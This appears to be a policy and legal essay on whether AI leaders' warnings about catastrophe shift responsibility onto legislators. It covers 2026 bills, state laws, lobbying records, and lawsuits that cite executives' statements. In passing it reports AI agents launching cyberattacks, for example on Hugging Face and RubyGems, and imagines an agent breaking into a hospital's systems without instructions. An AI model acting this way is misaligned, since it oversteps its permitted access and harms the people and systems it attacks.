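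Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave the companies the same answer as David Sacks, Trump's former AI chief. Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying America would lose its edge over China, but added, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Neither Johnson nor the companies can justify doing nothing by pointing to the other's refusal to act.

Johnson's answer also weakens the idea that the leaders have permission. The government has declined to make companies slow down, but nothing Trump or Johnson said obliges a leader to train a model he thinks is too dangerous.

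Members of Congress had plenty of proposals. Roll Call and Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, describe several:

- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks, and would override state laws on AI development for three years.
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.
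- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators.

The warnings did change some minds. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican. Sources told Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill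 would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

None of this became law before the November elections. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans couldn't agree on an approach and that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber by January. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing in late September was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

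Democrats then won both chambers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, and predicted hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models. But Trump had promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 34 and 12 more than Democrats have on WilmerHale's count.

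If the danger is as great as the leaders say, some of these politicians deserve serious blame. A party that delays action to gain an advantage after an election is like the landlord who ignores the leak. A legislator who has studied the evidence and honestly doubts that AI will escape control is less at fault, even if he is wrong. As with the plumber, the politicians' share of blame doesn't determine how much the leaders deserve.

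### The state laws

Several states acted while Congress didn't. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days and may not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns.

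SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers false reassurance as well as false alarms. It makes warnings more useful because legislators have more reason to rely on what a company tells them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on publishing safety frameworks but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that state legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill rewritten along the lines of SB 53. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, said the rewrite gutted the bill.

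Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further than either by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

These laws give the public and legislators much better information, but none requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. They are also under threat from the federal government. A White House policy framework released in March 2026 focused on overriding state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

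### What the companies lobbied for

A leader can't blame legislators for failing to pass rules that his own company fought. The companies' records differ a good deal.

| Measure | What the companies did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | OpenAI argued in 2022 that general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk | The final act does not treat them as high-risk by default |
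| California's SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; Musk supported it | The governor vetoed it |
| Proposed ten-year federal freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Amodei opposed it; OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Became law |
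| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic says it helped to pass it | Became law in a weaker form |
| Federal order on advanced models (May 2026) | OpenAI reportedly supported it; Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed it | Trump postponed it |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Anthropic says it helped to pass it | Became law |

Opposing a bill isn't necessarily obstruction, since some bills are badly written. Amodei argues that detailed safety rules drafted in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, which is why Anthropic supported transparency first. This defence is reasonable if the company supports stricter rules when the dangers become clearer. Anthropic has now proposed mandatory testing and promised substantial money to promote the idea. In early 2026 it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

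OpenAI's position has shifted more. Two years after Altman proposed licensing, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". Axios reported that Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Yet SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) says OpenAI reportedly backed the federal order of May 2026, which Trump shelved after other technology figures objected. In June, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their models.

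Bores has a stake in this dispute, because Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI rules, had made him one of its first targets. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Many of the fund's industry backers also despise Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*. Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's, but legislators still have good reason to wonder whether to believe the company's chief executive, who asks for regulation, or its president, who pays to defeat people who write it.

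Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are at least consistent, because they have played down the danger and argued against restrictions, so they can't claim to have passed on responsibility by warning people. Musk can claim he warned people early and supported SB 1047, but if the reports are right, he helped stop a federal order that would have given the government a larger role.

### Whether disclosure makes people less careful

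Giving a warning could even make a person behave worse, if he then feels that other people must look after themselves. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

The researchers asked participants to estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, each received advice from another participant who had examined the jar closely. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's guess was. They paid the others according to how high it was, which gave those advisers a reason to exaggerate, and told only some estimators about this incentive.

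Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators' own guesses averaged about $14, $17 and $18, respectively. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice by about $3 more, but the advice had risen by about $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who didn't.

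Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and that they may also have felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned. A 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found a similar effect with estimates of house prices. It also found that people judged biased advice to be more acceptable if the adviser's conflict of interest was known.

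Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) used a different advice game and found that disclosure made no difference either way. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid one, apparently so that they would have nothing to disclose.

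The comparison with AI leaders is loose because the advisers disclosed a motive rather than a danger, and the participants played for small sums and had no reputation to lose. Chief executives could also feel freer to take risks after giving a warning, but nobody seems to have tested this on them. Anthropic's leaders have warned more than most and have also delayed their next model, which doesn't fit the theory. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to treat candour as a precaution, since a leader who warns that his work is dangerous may feel more responsible without behaving any more carefully.

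### When a warning would shift some responsibility

A warning has the best chance of shifting responsibility if it is specific. Legislators can't do much with a warning that AI might end humanity some day. The extinction statement of 2023 named a danger but no remedy. Amodei's warning in September 2026 was much better, because he described agents that might take over the internet, said when this could happen and explained what he wanted governments to do. According to Basu, it persuaded Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, that "we must slow down development".

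The warning also has to reach people with the power to act. Congress and the president have that power. A voter has a little, though an election fought over many issues shows little about what voters think of AI. A farmer in a country with no AI companies has almost none, so a warning can't make the danger his responsibility.

Finally, a leader who gives a warning must not obstruct the people he has warned. He may oppose a bad bill, but he should say what he would accept in its place and support that when someone proposes it. His company's lobbyists and trade associations have to ask for the same things he does.

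If a leader meets all three conditions, he can fairly hold governments responsible for what only they can do, such as imposing rules on his rivals or negotiating with China, but not for what he could do himself. Congress may be to blame if no law stops a reckless competitor, but the leader still decides whether to train his own company's next model.

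## What courts could do with the statements, and whether that punishes candour

A leader who warns the public and then trains the next model leaves a record that lawyers can use against him. In 2026 consumers, non-profits and the state of Florida relied on AI executives' public statements in cases against their companies. If such statements help win lawsuits, a company's lawyers have a reason to tell its chief executive to say less.

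### How a remark becomes evidence

American courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their content is true. They do so mainly because the other side can't question the speaker. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets in most statements by the opposing party, because a company doesn't need a chance to question itself. A boast, a joke or a guess about the future can qualify, and the statement need not have seemed damaging at the time.

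The rule also covers what a company's employees say, while still employed, about matters within their jobs. Amodei's 25% estimate would probably count as Anthropic's own statement. So would Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, because alignment is his job. Coxon's remark about gambling with people's lives is harder to use. He posted it as he resigned, so a judge would have to decide whether he was still an employee.

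Altman wrote his February 2015 blog post before OpenAI existed, so it isn't a statement by an OpenAI employee. But Florida has sued Altman personally as well as the company, and the post is his own statement. Lawyers could also offer it only to show that he was aware of the danger, whether or not he was right about it. Courts don't treat a statement offered for that purpose as hearsay.

Press reports are harder to use as evidence, because a reporter's account of a speech is itself an out-of-court statement. Lawyers usually need a recording or a witness who was there. That matters for Altman's remark about the end of the world, because published versions of it differ. If one side reads out part of a statement, the other can generally insist on the rest, so jurors would hear Altman's "sort of" and his joke about great companies. A judge can also exclude a remark that is much more likely to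 inflame the jury than to inform it, and might well exclude a forecast of human extinction from a trial about a stolen password.

Even an admissible warning would prove only part of a plaintiff's case. Suppose an Anthropic agent breaks into a hospital's computers without instructions, and a patient dies because the records are unavailable. The patient's family could use Amodei's September warning about swarms of agents to show that the company knew of this kind of danger. The warning wouldn't show that this model was defective, that Anthropic had tested it badly, or that the break-in caused the death. For that the family would need the model's logs, the company's test results and expert witnesses. A p(doom) estimate would help them even less, since it covers every company's models and doesn't specify how the disaster would happen.

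A warning is stronger evidence when it closely describes what later went wrong. Specific warnings, which are the most useful to legislators, are therefore also the most dangerous to a company in court.

### An antitrust case made of public statements

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* say the executives' public statements were themselves the offence, not just evidence of what the executives knew. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). By their account, most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published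 his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want an injunction and three times their losses.

Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied on executives' public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They described the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their theory, Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' replies were acceptances. The hearsay rule hardly matters here because the court needs to know only that the executives made these statements, not whether the statements were true.

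The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver against him, because no such waiver exists. Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

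A company may ask for a waiver because it isn't sure it needs one, and a prudent lawyer might advise asking even if the talks were probably legal, so the request is weak evidence that they were illegal. Critics make a similarly weak inference when they say that a leader who warned of catastrophe and carried on must be reckless. The plaintiffs must also show that the companies agreed to do something. Musk's "Dario is right" endorses an opinion without committing him to delay a model.

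The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if the companies control safety through self-serving private agreements. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That concession is sensible, because since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected businesses from antitrust liability for lobbying the government together. A leader therefore takes much less legal risk by telling Congress that the whole industry should slow down than by telling his competitors.

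No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet. Even if the case fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to object the next time an executive wants to respond publicly to a rival's proposal.

### Stopping a company before anyone is hurt

Many states make it a crime to endanger people recklessly even if nobody is injured. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code defines the offence as recklessly doing something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. Someone who fires a gun into the air over a crowded street could be guilty of it. On paper, the offence fits the accusation against AI leaders very well, because it requires awareness of a risk but does not require that anyone be hurt. A public warning would be strong evidence of that awareness.

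Proving the danger would be much harder. Judges and jurors recognise most dangers by comparing them with things that have already killed people, such as falling bullets or bridges built from poor materials. No superintelligence has escaped human control, so a prosecutor would have to rely on forecasts, and some experts' forecasts are a hundred times higher than others'. She would do better to start with what AI agents have already done, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but that doesn't seem to have put anyone in physical danger. The offence is also fairly minor under the Code, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no general version of it.

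A state can also bring a civil case for public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with a right the public shares, for example by polluting a river. A judge can order the nuisance to stop. Judges occasionally act before any harm has occurred, but usually only if the harm is highly probable. A 5% chance of extinction doesn't meet that standard, even though most people would find it intolerable. Private citizens normally also have to show that they have suffered a different kind of harm from everybody else, which would be hard to do because extinction would harm everyone.

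Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes an individual's federal lawsuit for public nuisance, defective design, negligence and failure to warn. The suit relies partly on public statements by former safety researchers. Any statements they made after leaving OpenAI wouldn't count as the company's own under the federal rule, so the researchers would probably have to testify.

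The best-known attempt to stop an experiment that might destroy the world was *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that CERN was completing near Geneva. They feared that it might create tiny black holes, or the kind of matter that had caused concern about the Brookhaven collider. But their legal claim was only that American agencies had failed to do an environmental review that federal law required.

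The judge dismissed the case that September. The United States had paid for less than a tenth of the project and didn't control it, so she held that the environmental law did not apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because it found that Wagner had no standing to sue. He had shown only a speculative fear, not a credible threat of harm. The judges added that an order against American agencies would not have stopped CERN from running the collider in Europe. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

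People suing AI companies would have two advantages over Wagner. CERN's physicists had published detailed reasons for thinking that the collider was harmless, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said that the danger is real, so a judge would find it harder to call the plaintiffs' fear speculative. A court in San Francisco can also give orders to the companies that train the models. But a company's lawyers could use the replacement argument to contest standing, saying that an order against their client alone would make nobody safer because its rivals would carry on.

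In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), about the collider litigation, the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that judges who can't assess the physics could still assess the people vouching for it, for example by asking whether they have a stake in the answer. A judge could ask the same about AI executives. Their warnings would be more credible than their reassurances by this test, because a warning is usually worse for business.

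In November 2026 four non-profits asked a state judge in San Francisco to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own acknowledgements that AI could someday destroy humanity. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarises their central claim: the companies are "knowingly" building technology that poses catastrophic risks.

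The non-profits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. They name five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). But a business practice is unlawful under this statute only if it breaks some other law, and no law forbids building a superintelligence. The non-profits could argue instead that the practices are unfair. Either way, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff to deal with the practice, which may help the non-profits. The executives' warnings don't help them with any of these points. No defendant had responded by the day after the filing, and no ruling seems to have followed.

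In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues for an international offence that would suit the danger better. She calls it "postericide" and defines it as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction. Extinction would not have to occur for a court to convict someone, because the conduct only has to be fit to cause it.

An AI leader's signature on the 2023 extinction statement would be good evidence of awareness under McKinnon's definition. It is less clear whether a model that adds half a percentage point to the risk is "fit" to cause extinction. Three companies might together create a danger that clearly qualifies, while each says its own share doesn't. The crime McKinnon defines also leaves out negligence, so a leader who had never looked into the question would escape liability, while one who had looked and spoken up might not.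 No country could yet use it to prosecute an American executive. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which is more than recklessness, and the United States has never joined it.

### What Florida says OpenAI knew

Florida is pursuing OpenAI over harm that has already happened. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether the company was responsible for ChatGPT's part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors had already reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with the chatbot. In his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that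 the investigation was still under way in September.

ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to show what people at OpenAI knew. Someone who helps a murderer is normally guilty of murder only if he meant to help. Manslaughter requires less. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, jurors decide whether the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, that his conduct was likely to cause death or great injury. Altman's remarks about extinction would do little to prove that, because a person can believe that a future AI might escape human control without suspecting that today's chatbot will help somebody plan a shooting.

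Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on 1 June, in the first lawsuit by a state against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct.

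Florida makes two different claims about OpenAI's knowledge. The Florida Attorney General's office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Waagmeester (2026) also reports, in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, an argument that OpenAI should have known. Lawyers often plead both so that they can still win on negligence if they fail to prove recklessness.

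The charge of concealment concerns what OpenAI knew about harm to users, especially children. OpenAI might answer that its chief executive has warned people about AI for more than a decade. But a parent who read that a superintelligence might end the world would not have learned whether a chatbot was safe for a lonely 13-year-old.

The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* compares such cases to those against cigarette makers, who knew about the harm, gave inadequate warnings and advertised their products as safe. The comparison may fit Florida's claims about children, if OpenAI's internal documents support them. It doesn't fit the risk of extinction, because tobacco executives publicly denied what their own scientists were telling them, whereas Altman signed a public statement about that risk.

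Florida made more direct use of the warnings in September, after a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. He argued that the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). State lawyers called this a rare case in which the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction, and wrote that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier added that Altman could join the request if he meant what he said about slowing down.

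The state's lawyers overstated the endorsement. Altman supported pacing development across all frontier AI companies and a consistent set of federal rules, which isn't the same as accepting limits that apply only to his own company. But the motion at least connects the statements to the danger they describe, citing the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack American government websites. No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported.

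Florida faces other obstacles unrelated to what OpenAI knew. Rinkerman notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that courts must decide whether liability for a chatbot's answers would restrict free expression, whether a chatbot counts as a defective product, and how far a company must go to identify dangerous users.

### Damages for conscious disregard

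A jury can sometimes award an injured person punitive damages on top of compensation. In California the victim needs clear and convincing evidence of fraud, oppression or malice, and malice includes despicable conduct in "conscious disregard" of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, a director or a senior manager must have been aware of the danger. That is often hard to prove, because the person who noticed the problem may have been a junior engineer. If the chief executive has published essays about the danger, they help the victim prove that awareness.

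The statements would supply only part of what a court would need, though. In a 1979 drunk-driving case, California's Supreme Court required proof that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. A leader who put the risk at 2% could say he never thought the harm probable, and one who took expensive precautions could say he had tried to avoid it.

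Punitive damages also come too late for the worst outcomes, since nobody could collect them after an extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for that risk before a catastrophe happens, in a paper that first appeared in 2024 and is now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, he would have courts award punitive damages that reflect the risk of that disaster, even if the company was not malicious or reckless.

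Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weakness in a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. The same weakness has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a minor accident instead. To make the company bear the expected loss, a court would have to make it pay $10 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.01) whenever a minor accident occurred. A company that foresaw this would have a reason to fix the weakness in advance.

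If the minor accident did $50 million of damage, the punitive award would be 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people who aren't part of the case. Weil's damages would be for harm that hasn't happened to anyone, so courts might well reject them. The award also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the court put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, the award would rise to $100 billion.

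Weil's plan would make a leader's state of mind matter less, which should make candour less risky. But a court would still need an estimate of the probability of disaster, and a chief executive's own public figure would be the easiest to use.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to rely mainly on negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky work brings to other people. He would widen developers' duty of care so that people could claim for economic or emotional injury if a model caused it by behaving much like a serious human wrongdoer. If a model did something closely resembling a deliberate crime, he would also let the victim take the case to a jury without further proof that the company had been careless. That victim would have less need to find an admission in the chief executive's interviews.

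### Whether juries punish companies for studying a risk

Lawyers who worry about candour often cite the Ford Pinto case. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning Richard Grimshaw, who was 13. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld that sum in 1981 because there was evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and that they could have made it much safer for about $15 a car.

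The case became notorious because of a Ford memo that put a price on human life. Ford estimated that an $11 improvement to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, along with injuries and burned vehicles, for a total benefit of about $50 million. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, showed that most people had misunderstood the memo. Ford had prepared it for federal regulators and used their figure for the value of a life. The memo covered fuel leaks in rollovers of all American cars, not Pintos hit from behind, and the Grimshaw jury never saw it.

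Ford also stood trial in Indiana for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto. The jury acquitted the company in 1980. The case is a rare prosecution for recklessness over a product's design.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for weighing risks. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read accounts of cases, including one in which a car's faulty wiring caused fires that killed four people a year. A change to prevent the fires would have cost $16 million, or $400 for each of 40,000 cars. In one version, the company had done no analysis and didn't believe the risk was significant. In others, it had compared the cost with the value of the lives at stake and decided not to make the change. In some of these, it valued each life at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded to victims' families,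 and in others at the $3 million favoured by federal regulators.

Participants were harsher towards the company if it had analysed the risk. They also tended to award more if it had used the higher value of life, apparently because they used that figure as a starting point for their awards.

Viscusi's participants read short summaries and didn't deliberate with other jurors, so real juries might behave differently. The first result may not be a mistake. Punitive damages are meant for conscious disregard, and a company that has calculated that four people will die each year knows about the danger, while one that thinks the risk is insignificant does not. The second result is harder to defend, because both companies that did an analysis knew the same facts, but participants were harsher on the one that placed a higher value on its customers' lives.

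No leader of a frontier AI company seems to have published a calculation weighing the added risk against the benefits. The study may help to explain why, since any competent lawyer would advise against writing one down.

Ramakrishnan thinks that the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends on the developers to discover those risks. He therefore thinks lawsuits aren't enough on their own, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that companies are investigating properly.

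There is little sign so far that lawsuits have silenced the leaders. Amodei and Altman both published new warnings on 30 November, less than three weeks after the non-profits sued. But nobody outside the companies can know how many warnings lawyers deleted. Securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose risks, which Anthropic's lawyers had to consider when they prepared its S-1.

### A legal shield for warnings

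American courts already prevent one kind of useful behaviour from being used as proof of fault. Suppose a customer falls down a shop's stairs and the owner fits a handrail the next day. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the customer can't use the new handrail to prove that the owner was negligent. Otherwise owners might leave their stairs dangerous until the trial was over. The customer can still use it for other purposes, for example if the owner claims that a handrail couldn't be fitted.

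Legislators could write a similar rule to stop anyone from using AI leaders' warnings to prove their fault. But warnings are not much like repairs. A handrail makes stairs safer by itself, while a warning makes people safer only if someone acts on it. A handrail fitted after an accident also reveals little about what the owner knew beforehand, but a warning given before the harm is often the best evidence of what the speaker knew.

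A complete ban on using the statements as evidence would therefore go too far. A leader could tell the world that there was a 25% chance of disaster and later tell a jury that he had no idea his work was dangerous. The ban would also cover statements that he had other reasons to make, such as attracting investors or influencing legislators, so the public would lose important evidence and might gain very little candour.

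Narrower protections exist elsewhere. California does not allow expressions of sympathy after an accident to be used as evidence of liability, but it does allow any statement of fault that comes with them. American pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the mistake was deliberate or criminal or led to an accident. The reports are useful because they are specific and go to people who study them.

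AI companies could have similar protection for reports of dangerous test results and near misses. If a company promptly sent a report to a regulator or an independent evaluator, nobody could use the report itself to prove the company's fault. The protection should not cover the underlying facts, so a victim could still obtain the model's logs and question the engineers. It also should not cover essays and interviews, because leaders seem willing to make these public statements without it.

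A duty to report gives companies less choice about staying silent and less to gain from it, although they may still look less hard for problems they would have to disclose. California's SB 53 already requires reports of serious safety incidents. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told OPB that a mass shooting in Canada had shown the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

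Judges could also address Viscusi's finding without hiding anything from the jury, by instructing jurors that studying a danger is not in itself a sign of guilt and that they should judge the company by what it did with the results. Anthropic would presumably want jurors who heard Amodei's warnings to hear about the six-week delay as well. A leader who gave the same warnings but changed nothing would have more reason to want the warnings excluded.
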